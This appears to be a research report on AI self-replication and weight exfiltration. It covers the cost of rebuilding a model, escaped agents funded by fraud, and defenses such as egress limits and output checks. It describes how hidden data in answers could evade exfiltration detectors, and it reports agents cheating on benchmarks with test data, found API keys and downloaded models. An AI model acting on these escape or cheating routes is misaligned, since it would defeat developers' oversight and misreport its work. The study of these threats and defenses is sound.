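Zhou and Freeman expect models with 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2 on their test by the end of 2026 if such models keep improving at their historical rate. They call this a rough estimate and say small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon afterwards.

Puri (2026) collected benchmark results for over 5,000 language models and found that abilities once limited to frontier systems had spread to models that run on consumer devices. Puri attributes the spread to quantization, other kinds of compression and the use of models as agents.

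Qwen3.6-27B, a model of about this size, had already made a chain of copies on easier hardware in the Palisade experiment. It and the slightly larger Gemma 4 31B also passed the November test in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, though designing a replicator is only part of what the forecast requires. These results make it plausible that a small model will soon match GLM-5.2, if none has already.

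Even a match would not be enough for the worm to run on TV boxes. At 4 bits per weight, a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 15 gigabytes, so it would need at least four boxes even if they had nothing else in memory, and Anthropic used 15 boxes for a slightly smaller model. The worm would have to take over several devices and make them work together before a new copy could produce its first token. Saxton's 1-billion-parameter model fits on one device, but it made up a garage light, which makes it a poor candidate for a long sequence of steps.

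### What this means for a frontier model

Both studies tested small open-weight models in networks that researchers built for the purpose. The models spread, or came close to it, but this does not show that a frontier model could do the same with its own weights. Nolan reports that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, nearly 200 times as many as Gemma 4 26B.

Even the trillion-parameter example model would be impractical on TV boxes. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up half a terabyte, which would fill the memory of 125 boxes. It also uses 50 billion parameters per token, about 12 times as many as Gemma. If the boxes took as long per parameter as Anthropic's did, the model would write one token every 32 seconds and take almost four days to write 10,000. Copying the file over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take 11 hours, compared with 17 minutes for Gemma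 at the same precision.

A single large server would be enough, however. Eight H100 chips together have 640 gigabytes of memory, which would hold the compressed example model with some room for its working memory. A copy of a frontier model of that size would not need a data center, but it would need one of the relatively few machines with this much fast memory, and the machine's owner might notice somebody else using it.

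## Cost estimates for a model that has lost its weights

A model without weights cannot run, so someone else would have to rebuild it. That could be a person, or another model that has taken over the old agent's instructions and memory. The cost estimates below are for rebuilding the trillion-parameter example model with chips rented at market rates.

### What each route costs

An Nvidia H100 chip can in theory do about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. In training it reaches perhaps 4 × 10^14, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other chips. At that rate, one GPU hour provides 4 × 10^14 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP, so a new training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP takes 6.25 million GPU hours.

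EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an H100 price of $2.74 an hour in actual mid-October transactions and a median advertised price of $3.53. Retraining would cost about $17 million at the first price and $22 million at the second. Newer chips do not seem to make retraining cheaper. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts a B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, which is about three and a half times the H100's October transaction price, but a B200 does only a little over twice as much arithmetic per hour.

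For the distillation route, suppose the student is an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens generated by the original model. That token count is the top of Lambert's range for the three campaigns Anthropic reported in February. Training the student takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^11) = 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating those tokens with the original takes another 2 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^11) = 4 × 10^22 FLOP.

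| Item | FLOP | H100 hours | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the example model | 9 × 10^24 | 6.25 million | $17 million |
| Train the 30-billion-parameter student | 7.2 × 10^22 | 50,000 | $137,000 |
| Have the teacher write 400 billion tokens | 4 × 10^22 | 28,000 | $76,000 |
| Run a copy of the original on eight H100s for a year | Depends on use | 70,000 | $192,000 |

The student and its lessons together cost $213,000, one eightieth of the price of retraining. That is also close to what it costs to run a copied file for a year. (The teacher's share is probably too low, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train.)

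The low price depends on things a rebuilder might not have. One is a base model that someone else has already paid to train. Training it on 30 trillion tokens would take 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP and cost about $10 million at the same rate. The teacher must also still be running, or someone must have saved its text. A rebuilder who buys the text through an API pays the developer's price rather than the cost of the chips. At a hypothetical $10 per million tokens, the text would cost $4 million, and retraining would cost about four times as much as rebuilding instead of eighty times.

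The resulting student is weaker than the original model. It has 3% of the parameters, would store less knowledge, and would probably keep its own base model's refusals and character. A rebuilder who accepts an even narrower result can pay much less. Training the same student on a dataset the size of R1's, 6.4 billion tokens, would take about 800 GPU hours, or $2,200. Training s1 took seven GPU hours, which would cost about $20.

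The $17 million estimate for retraining is also incomplete. It covers one successful run and excludes reinforcement learning and the cost of the training text. A rebuilder without the original recipe would have to run experiments too, and if these took as large a share of the compute as they did at MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the cost would at least double.

### How fast the price falls

Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of skill. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100s, the record time fell by a factor of 31 between May 2024 and March 2026, from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. METR (2026) classified all 77 records set in that period.

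Contestants got most of that gain from other people's work. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques for 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest for only 1.6. This is encouraging for a rebuilder, who could read the same papers. But the contest overstates how fast training in general gets cheaper, because its starting code lagged behind then-current research and because it rewards using the chips better as well as doing less arithmetic.

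METR cites two analyses, by Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach, that go back to the original GPT-2 of 2019. In both, the arithmetic needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 per year. An older paper, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), estimated a considerably faster decline, with the required compute halving about every eight months. After three years, the $17 million run would cost about $3.8 million at a rate of 1.65 per year and $760,000 at the faster rate. Retraining would cost as little as the student does today after almost nine years at the slower rate, or a little over four at the faster one.

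These projections assume a constant rental price, but H100 prices were rising in late November. The projections may also be too optimistic for a small operator. According to METR, Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that the largest gains came from innovations that help more at larger scale, so someone training small models benefits less than a frontier developer does.

Some improvements would let a rebuilder use less compute for training but require more for each answer. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining compute to match OpenAI's first reasoning models on mathematics and science tests, although the reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the compute. But reasoning models also write far more, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output grew 10 to 20 times longer with extended thinking. In Epoch AI's rough breakdown, the longer thinking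 contributed about as much to the gain as the training did. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain, and about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked showed essentially no improvement.

Waiting for someone else to release a comparable model may be cheaper than any of these approaches. *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (Epoch AI, August 2025) found that models able to run on a single high-end gaming GPU matched the best models of 6 to 12 months before. Open-weight models that need a server are about four months behind the best models. A rebuilder who wants to recover a level of skill and spends a year raising $17 million will usually be able to download something as good before the training run starts. Retraining makes sense only for someone who wants a model that differs from what others release, or who expects those releases to stop.

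### Whether an agent could do the training

An agent with enough money would still need to know how to train a model. *PostTrainBench* tests the last stage of training, which turns a base model that only continues text into a useful assistant. In the original study, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small base model, a benchmark to improve on, internet access, and ten hours on one H100 GPU, but no starter code or training data. They used four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations.

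In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a Gemma model to write short Python programs. It found a dataset, wrote a filter to remove test questions, and started training on 203,000 examples. Training timed out after almost six hours, 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed an error caused by a missing file, and trained again. The resulting model solved 37.3% of the problems, up from zero. The whole attempt cost $4.62 in API fees.

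The table gives weighted averages over the seven benchmarks. The last row covers the developers' own releases of the same models.

| Who did the post-training | Score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 |
| GLM-5.2 in the TrainExplorer harness | 39.0 |
| The models' developers | 51.1 |

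The scores overstate what the first agents achieved. The base models failed partly because they did not answer in the required format, and they scored 18.1 when the prompt included a few worked examples. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 scored lower than that. The later scores are harder to attribute to formatting. Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, closed about 5% of the gap between the base model and the official release, while the best system in *TrainExplorer* (2026), from this November, closed 72%. *TrainExplorer* does not include Claude Fable 5 in its comparison.

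Much of the latest gain came from the harness. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7 in Claude Code and 39.0 in TrainExplorer, which gives the agent a library of over 300 papers on training and lets it change only one part of the process at a time. Agents otherwise tend to stay with their first idea. GLM-5.2 switched strategy in 9.5% of cases in Claude Code and 37.5% in TrainExplorer.

Agents sometimes train a model to a higher score on a single test than its developers did. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought a Gemma model to 89% on a test of calling software functions, where Google's own version scored 67%. Rank and colleagues point out that Google spent thousands of GPU hours building a model for general use, while the agent only had to improve one skill. A model rebuilding itself would need to recover its general abilities, so it would need thousands of GPU hours too.

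Some agents cheated in these tests by training on the test questions, some by using API keys they had found to generate training data without permission, and some by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own work. The benchmark penalizes submitting a downloaded model, but downloading one would be the cheapest option for an agent that has to get a working model by any means.

An agent doesn't have to be large to do this work. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, built 281 practice tasks from published research and recorded frontier models working on them. They then fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 324 good sessions. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8 in the same set-up. Distillation can therefore transfer the skill of training models to a model that runs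 on a single server.

Gao and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never used a larger model as a teacher, while GLM-5.2 did so in 2 of its 28 runs and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 10. Without prompting, several capable agents thus rarely choose this cheap way to rebuild a model. Gao and colleagues didn't test whether their model could train an improved successor of itself, which they leave for future work.

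### Pretraining and research

Post-training starts from a finished base model. For pretraining, the evidence comes mostly from the NanoGPT speedrun. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of its records into tasks. The agent got the training code for one record and had to match the next. They scored it by the fraction of the human speedup it recovered:

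fraction recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − next record's time)

If a human record cut training time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent got it down to 9, the agent recovered half of the speedup. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. The best agent recovered about 46% when it had pseudocode, a description and a short paper explaining what the humans had changed. When an agent had to build on its own earlier results instead of the human code, it recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third. This is a bad sign for a model trying to rebuild itself, because it would have no human records to use.

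The models in that study, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones do far better. Four of the 77 records in METR's dataset credit an AI agent alongside a human. METR judged the ideas in these records fairly shallow but similar to those in other recent entries, and one agent found a bug that people had missed for months. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) reported on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. Agents using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks, and Opus got the count down to 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990.

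Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* then removed the agents' internet access and ran 18 models from a weaker starting point of 3,290 steps. The human record was by then 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 after nearly nine days, closing 82% of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54%, Kimi K3 52% and GPT-5.5 only 8%. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found the same good ideas, but the better models handled them more carefully, repeating doubtful experiments and returning to ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe.

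In May, GPT-5.5 could read other contestants' work and had far more computing time, which could explain why its two results look inconsistent. An agent with internet access that was trying to rebuild a model would be in the same position as GPT-5.5 in May. Even so, the two-week May run took 14,000 hours on H200 chips, worth at least $38,000 at the H100's price, to get 2% below the human baseline on a toy model. Research by trial and error uses a lot of compute, which an agent would have to pay for even if its own work were free.

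All these tests are tiny compared with rebuilding a model. The record speedrun takes about 0.2 GPU hours and a PostTrainBench run takes 10, while training the student in the cost estimate would take 50,000 and retraining would take 6.25 million. METR warns that training a 124-million-parameter model probably looks very different from training one with over 100 billion. Large runs bring problems that small ones don't, such as chips that fail midway or training that goes wrong after weeks.

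There is little public evidence from larger projects. METR (2026) noted in July that 4 of 18 respondents to an Anthropic survey thought Claude Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its harness. METR also noted that such answers are hard to turn into a measure of acceleration. Current agents could probably carry out the distillation route with an existing base model, since the steps resemble what they already do in PostTrainBench, but nobody has shown an agent managing a frontier-scale pretraining run alone.

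### Income and chips

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) examined whether AI agents outside anyone's control could support a large population of copies, and found no decisive barrier to their doing so. METR illustrated their possible income with business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to redirect payments. Agents that captured 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR also thought authorities might struggle to shut down agents whose chips were spread over many hidden sites.

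An income of $200 million a year, all spent on H100s at $2.74 an hour, would buy 73 million GPU hours. That is enough to keep about 8,300 chips running continuously, or to retrain the example model almost twelve times. If METR's illustration is even roughly right, lack of money would not prevent a population of agents from retraining a model of this size.

The 5% is only an assumption, and the agents would have to compete with existing criminals and avoid being stopped by the police. Identity checks also stopped the models in the 2025 *RepliBench* tests, from which Black, Stickland and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat. Newer models may get past such checks, but the checks show that a model with money may still be unable to spend it on chips.

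Larger numbers of chips are harder to rent. One copy of the example model needs eight chips, at about $530 a day, and EconoTimes' sample of advertised H100 prices alone covered 34 providers. Retraining the model in 90 days takes about 2,900 chips with fast connections between them. Few companies rent out clusters of that size, and they would normally want to know who the customer is. The student model could train on 64 chips in about a month.

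### Training on scattered machines

A rebuilder that couldn't rent a large cluster might try to combine many small ones, but communication between them would be slow. In ordinary training, each machine works on different text, and after each step the machines all exchange their proposed changes to the weights. For a 30-billion-parameter model at two bytes per number, that is 60 gigabytes per step. Sending that much takes eight minutes over a one-gigabit connection, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

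*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reduced communication between sites by letting each one train alone for hundreds of steps before they combined their changes. With eight sites, it matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar method used to train a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, with up to 14 servers at a time on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, slightly less than the compute for the student in the cost estimate. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a larger run, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens. It took nearly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a nineteenth of the example model's training compute.

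Distance is therefore no longer a fundamental obstacle, but memory still is. In these methods, each site has to hold the whole model and the extra numbers that training keeps for every weight, usually about 16 bytes per parameter in total. The 30-billion-parameter student needs 480 gigabytes and fits on a server with eight H100s. The trillion-parameter model needs 16 terabytes, so every site would need about 25 of those servers. Scattered training would let a rebuilder use several medium-sized clusters in place of one large one, but it wouldn't make TV boxes useful. By the estimate given earlier, a botnet of two million of them can do as much arithmetic as 40 H100s, which would take almost 18 years to retrain the example model even if memory and communication were no problem.

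Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across machines because most of the work is generating attempts, which a machine can do with only a copy of the current weights. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way on chips from volunteers around the world, but the training started from a finished reasoning model and improved it only modestly.

All these projects also worked openly with willing participants. A hidden network would lose machines whenever an owner or the police noticed something, and the remaining sites would have to recover each time.

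### Whether a fugitive model could keep up

Researchers disagree about how much it would matter if a model escaped with its weights, or a good substitute, once its developers had built better models.

Skeptics first object that a fugitive model would have far less compute than the leading developers. The 8,300 chips in the example above are a lot for a criminal enterprise, but xAI alone had about 200,000 in its Memphis cluster in 2025, or 24 times as many. Training GPT-5 at current H100 prices would cost about $126 million, based on Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training compute. The same income could just about pay for one such run a year, and GPT-5 is already over a year old. The fugitive would have to improve as fast as the leading developers with a small fraction of their resources, some of which it would have to use for hiding and earning money. It would also become easier to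 find as it ran more copies and did more work. The authorities can block payments for chips even where they can't prevent the crimes that earned the money.

People who take the threat more seriously mostly accept this, but they worry about what happens if the developers slow down. A government can find a company through its employees and buildings and order it to stop, but a fugitive model has neither and would have no reason to obey. If its only handicap were having 24 times less compute, and training methods kept improving at the rates above, it could match the developers' present models in about six years at the slower rate or three at the faster. Safety research done during a pause would then have to finish within that time.

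Skeptics answer that governments able to enforce a pause on the world's largest companies could also restrict chips enough to deprive an escaped model of computing power. They seem right that this would limit the model's growth, but it is less clear that governments could eliminate it, because many capable chips are already in private hands and a model needs only eight to keep running. The catch-up estimate is also too pessimistic about a pause, because methods improve largely through large experiments run by well-funded developers, and many of those experiments would stop.

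In a fictional variant of the *AI 2027* scenario, posted on LessWrong, self-replicating AIs spread from mid-2026 and cause crises that push governments to cooperate earlier than in the original story. Mid-2026 has passed, and the agents that broke out of test environments this year do not appear to have copied out their own weights.

Both sides tend to assume that an escaped model would improve by training itself. An agent that lost its weights but kept its other files could instead switch to each new open-weight model as it came out. It would stay a few months behind the frontier at no training cost, as long as companies kept publishing weights. Someone worried about crime or sabotage would have as much reason to fear that agent as one still running its original weights.

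## Barriers: guarding weights and limiting outputs

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own machines because customers never need them. It must still give customers the model's outputs, so it can only limit how much a rival learns from those outputs.

### Keeping the weights in

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, explains why weights deserve special protection. A thief who has them needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and chips to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

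Weights are also easier to guard than most of what goes into a model, because they take up terabytes and few employees need to read the whole file. The developer can let other employees use the model through software that doesn't allow them to copy the weights. The architecture is harder to guard because many employees need to know it and an engineer can memorize it.

RAND defined five security levels according to which attackers a system can probably stop. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) summarizes them as follows.

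| Level | Attacks the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Most moderate-effort or untargeted attacks by professionals |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the same institutions |

The wording for SL5 is more cautious and requires only that someone could plausibly claim such protection. Reaching that level takes years, so the first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) concentrates on measures that developers must plan far in advance, such as building facilities and buying hardware. Some of these measures depart significantly from current practice.

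A secure data center protects only the copies inside it. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, Lisa Thiergart noted that AI developers sometimes also kept weights on researchers' laptops, but she expected this to become rarer. The training recipe is even harder to confine. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to this know-how, which is spread across code, documents and people's memories. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it, which would help someone train a similar model from scratch.

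### Slowing the file down

Because the weights are so large, a developer can protect them by limiting how fast data leaves the data center. The example model's file is 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. At 1 gigabit per second, copying it takes about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 93 days, which gives the developer much more time to notice. A thief who first compressed the weights to 4 bits each would need half as long. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing data in 2025 as part of its ASL-3 safeguards, stricter protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4.

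The limit has to cover all the data leaving the facility because, as Rinberg and colleagues point out, an attacker who controlled 10,000 servers could send a ten-thousandth of the weights file from each.

But the model's answers also have to leave the servers. At roughly four bytes per token, 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for some 300 people receiving 100 tokens per second each but far too little for a popular service. Rinberg and colleagues use the example of a provider that sends out a terabyte a day, an average of 93 megabits per second. An attacker in control of that provider's servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers and, in the worst case, send out the whole file in about a day.

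A limit on data volume is even less effective against distillation. The estimated 6.4 billion tokens in R1's fine-tuning dataset are about 26 gigabytes of text, which a 1-megabit-per-second connection could transmit in two and a half days.

### Checking that outputs are genuine

To stop attackers from hiding data in answers, Rinberg and colleagues propose checking that the answers came from the model. The software that picks each token uses random numbers, which it generates from a starting number called the seed. With the same weights, prompt and seed, another machine should therefore pick the same tokens. The developer logs all prompts, answers and seeds, and a separate, trusted machine checks a random sample. Checking an answer takes less time than generating it, because the machine can process a finished answer in one pass.

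The two machines sometimes produce different tokens because chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, which can change the choice between two nearly tied tokens. This affected about 2% of tokens in the experiments. If an attacker could choose freely between two tokens at those points and nowhere else, the answers would carry an average of 0.02 hidden bits per token, compared with 17 if the attacker could freely choose every token from a vocabulary of 130,000.

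In tests on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the check reduced the information an attacker could send out to less than 0.5% of what was possible without it, with a false-positive rate below 1%. A theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days. By then the stolen model might be worth little, since open-weight models have recently trailed the best models by only about four months.

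These figures hold only if the attacker has no other way to get data out, can't tamper with the logs or the checking machine, and can't predict which answers the machine will check. The method also doesn't cover a model whose intended behavior includes revealing its own weights, although ordinary models have no access to their weights.

Turning mismatches into a useful alarm is harder. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that between 41% and 87% of honest responses contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model. They therefore designed a test that accumulates evidence over many responses. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies the score after each response by

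1 + λ × (A − q)

A is 1 if the response contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise. The number q is a cautious estimate of how often honest responses contain one, and λ sets how much each response affects the score. On honest traffic the multiplier averages no more than 1, so the score seldom grows large. The full test averages seven such scores, each for mismatches of a different size, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. If future traffic resembles the traffic used to set q, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs.

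In 1,000 simulated streams of 250 responses for each model, the test never raised a false alarm. It always caught an attacker who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 responses. An attacker who knew the seed could do better, and on one of the four models went undetected while sending 0.03 bits per token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried the earlier rule from Rinberg and colleagues, raising an alarm at the first token the rule classed as dangerous. This flagged nearly every honest stream. Rinberg and colleagues had let each developer decide how to combine the evidence, so the result counts against one way of using their rule.

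At 0.03 bits per token, the example model's weights would take about 270 trillion tokens to send, or three years of traffic at a terabyte a day. A 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000 tokens. Checking outputs can therefore make stealing a large model impractically slow, but it can't protect small secrets.

### Hiding the reasoning

A rival that distills a model collects genuine answers, which pass any such check, so developers try to make the answers less useful for training. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic show users only summaries of some models' reasoning. Many companies have also restricted access to token probabilities, partly because of the final-layer extraction described earlier.

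Student models usually do better when trained on full reasoning traces than on answers alone, so withholding the traces should hurt them. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether providing only summaries of the reasoning has this effect. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on either a larger Qwen model's full traces or rough reconstructions that a weak model made from summaries. The student trained on reconstructions did worse at first, but after both students went through reinforcement learning, they performed essentially the same on the harder mathematics tests. Results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers.

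Javaheri and colleagues' explanation is that distillation increases the number of problems a student can solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve them more reliably. Rough traces seem good enough for the first step. The experiments covered only mathematics and students with at most 3 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in larger models. But the companies accused of distillation do use reinforcement learning, so a defense that works only before that stage would do little to stop them.

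Developers could hide more of a model's output, but that would make the model less useful to ordinary users. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps as a rival who is collecting proofs for training. Javaheri and colleagues think the trade-off is more reasonable in narrow, dangerous fields. Anthropic blocks Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity queries. This reportedly foiled one distillation attempt, but it also makes the model less useful to people who defend computer systems.

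### Text that makes a student worse

In *antidistillation sampling*, the developer changes the model's choice of words so that its reasoning still reaches the right answer but harms a student trained on it. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, use a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student. They make a second copy of the stand-in and change its weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen task. If the worse copy gives a token a higher probability than the original stand-in does, training on that token probably pushes a student in the wrong direction. The teacher then picks its next token using adjusted scores:

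score(j) = log p_T(j) / τ + λ × (log p_worse(j) − log p_stand-in(j)) / ε

Here p_T(j) is the teacher's own probability for token j, τ is the temperature, and ε is the size of the change to the stand-in's weights. A larger λ harms students more but also makes the teacher's text worse.

Savani and colleagues tested this on grade-school mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student from a different family than the stand-in. The teacher still got 70% of the problems right, but training on its traces left the student worse than it had been before distillation. Making the teacher's text more random had the same effect only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. Libon and colleagues calculate that a 20% drop in the teacher's accuracy leads to a drop of about 40% in the student's.

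Measuring only accuracy underestimates the harm to users. In one published example, the teacher model was asked about a painter's sales. It repeated the word "fiber" several times and wrote that its main role was to provide a kind of network request, then worked out the correct answer. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes reasoning that switched languages in the middle of an English question, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) gives an example that ended in a single repeated character. Both papers propose cleaner variants.

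Such flaws also make the defense easier to overcome. Libon and colleagues found that just deleting repetitive passages before training raised the student's accuracy significantly. Javaheri and colleagues tested three strengths of the defense, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the two milder versions did almost as well as a student trained on the undefended teacher. Only students trained on the strongest version still lagged, but that version also made the teacher useless to customers. Even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial product.

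### Recognizing a campaign

Developers can also try to find out who is collecting the outputs. Anthropic has tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, the kinds most often set up fraudulently. It also looks for patterns in the requests. A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning is harmless, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on it are probably gathering training data.

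The Frontier Model Forum warns that every common distillation method also has harmless uses. Even an accurate detector would therefore flag many innocent customers. Suppose 100 out of a million accounts are extracting data, and a detector catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 10,100 accounts, of which only 99 would be guilty. Analyzing accounts in groups gives stronger evidence, but the developer has to know which accounts belong together.

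That is difficult when requests pass through other companies. CNAS describes four kinds of evidence: the text of the requests, the customer's identity, the network address and the customer's behavior over time. A developer sees all four on its own API, but much less when requests come through another company.

| How the request arrives | Who sees the text | Who may know the real customer |
|---|---|---|
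| Developer's own API | The developer | The developer |
| Cloud platform, such as Amazon's | The cloud company | The cloud company |
| Routing service that serves many models | The company running the model | The routing service |
| Unauthorized reseller | The company running the model | At most the reseller |

Amazon promises customers that it won't share their inputs or the outputs with the models' developers. This protects ordinary businesses' privacy, but it can keep Anthropic from noticing a distillation campaign against Claude. Routing services can replace a customer's credentials with their own and spread the requests over several providers, so that each provider sees only a fraction. Anyone can run such routing software privately, and then no outside company has a record of the customer. Resellers mix distillation requests with ordinary ones and treat bans as a business expense. One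 reseller, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its operating costs.

CNAS proposes that companies share coded fingerprints of suspicious prompts, so they could spot matching campaigns without revealing the prompts. Companies hesitate to share this evidence because they are unsure whether antitrust and privacy law allows it. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from a policy institute, argues that better detection would not be enough, because a banned account costs the company extracting a model's abilities far less than those abilities are worth.

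The record so far supports that view. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, so detection can work. But Anthropic says Alibaba's much larger campaign took place after Anthropic announced its new defenses in February.

### After a copy gets out

A developer can stop a model on its own servers because it knows where they are and controls them. Once someone has copied the weights elsewhere, the developer has to find every copy and persuade or compel each holder to delete it. Copying doesn't degrade the file, so one overlooked copy can replace all the others.

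If investigators find each copy with probability p, and the searches are independent, they find all n copies with probability pⁿ. If p is 99%, they would find all of 100 copies about 37% of the time, and all of 1,000 copies about once in 23,000 attempts. They usually wouldn't know n, so they couldn't tell whether they had found every copy.

The weights of leading models have already leaked. RAND knows of one clear case of an irreversible leak and one more debatable case, citing the leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. It also sees no value in guarding particular copies once a model's weights are public.

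A stored copy does nothing until someone runs it, and running it is harder to hide than storing it. The example model fits on an ordinary disk drive but needs about eight H100 chips to run at a useful speed. Cloud companies can shut down the copies they find on their machines, websites can remove public downloads, and companies can revoke any passwords or close any payment accounts that an escaped agent is using. These measures can reduce the number of running copies even if nobody can delete all the stored ones. They work less well against small models, which run on hardware that many people own.

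The developer also can no longer correct a stolen copy of the model. If the developer finds a dangerous flaw in a model on its own servers, it can fix the flaw for all users at once. Someone with a stolen copy can ignore the fix and also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

Outputs are just as hard to take back. Closing an account stops new requests but leaves the saved text with whoever collected it. A student model trained on that text can run without the teacher model, and other developers can train more models on the student's answers. Anthropic warns that if the student's developer publishes its weights, the abilities it gained spread beyond any single government's control.

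## Laws and safety policies that count compute or replication

Several laws place duties on AI developers once the compute used to train one of their models exceeds a fixed threshold. Copying a model requires no training, and distilling one requires comparatively little, so someone who does either is unlikely to reach the threshold.

### Why regulators count operations

Lawmakers wanted to regulate only the few developers whose models might be dangerous, so they needed a test that a company could apply before training, when there is no model to examine. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, explains that compute combines a model's size and the amount of training data into one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. Developers also have to reserve chips in advance, so they know early whether a training run will cross the threshold. The Commission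 concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%.

The EU's AI Act uses two training-compute thresholds. A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the market, must then document it and follow a copyright policy. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model rivals the most advanced ones, and the provider must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and secure the model against attackers. A provider can contest this presumption, for example with benchmark results, and the Commission can place a model below the threshold in the same category. Since August 2026, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

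California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 computing operations used in training. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill covered models that took over 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

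### What goes into the total

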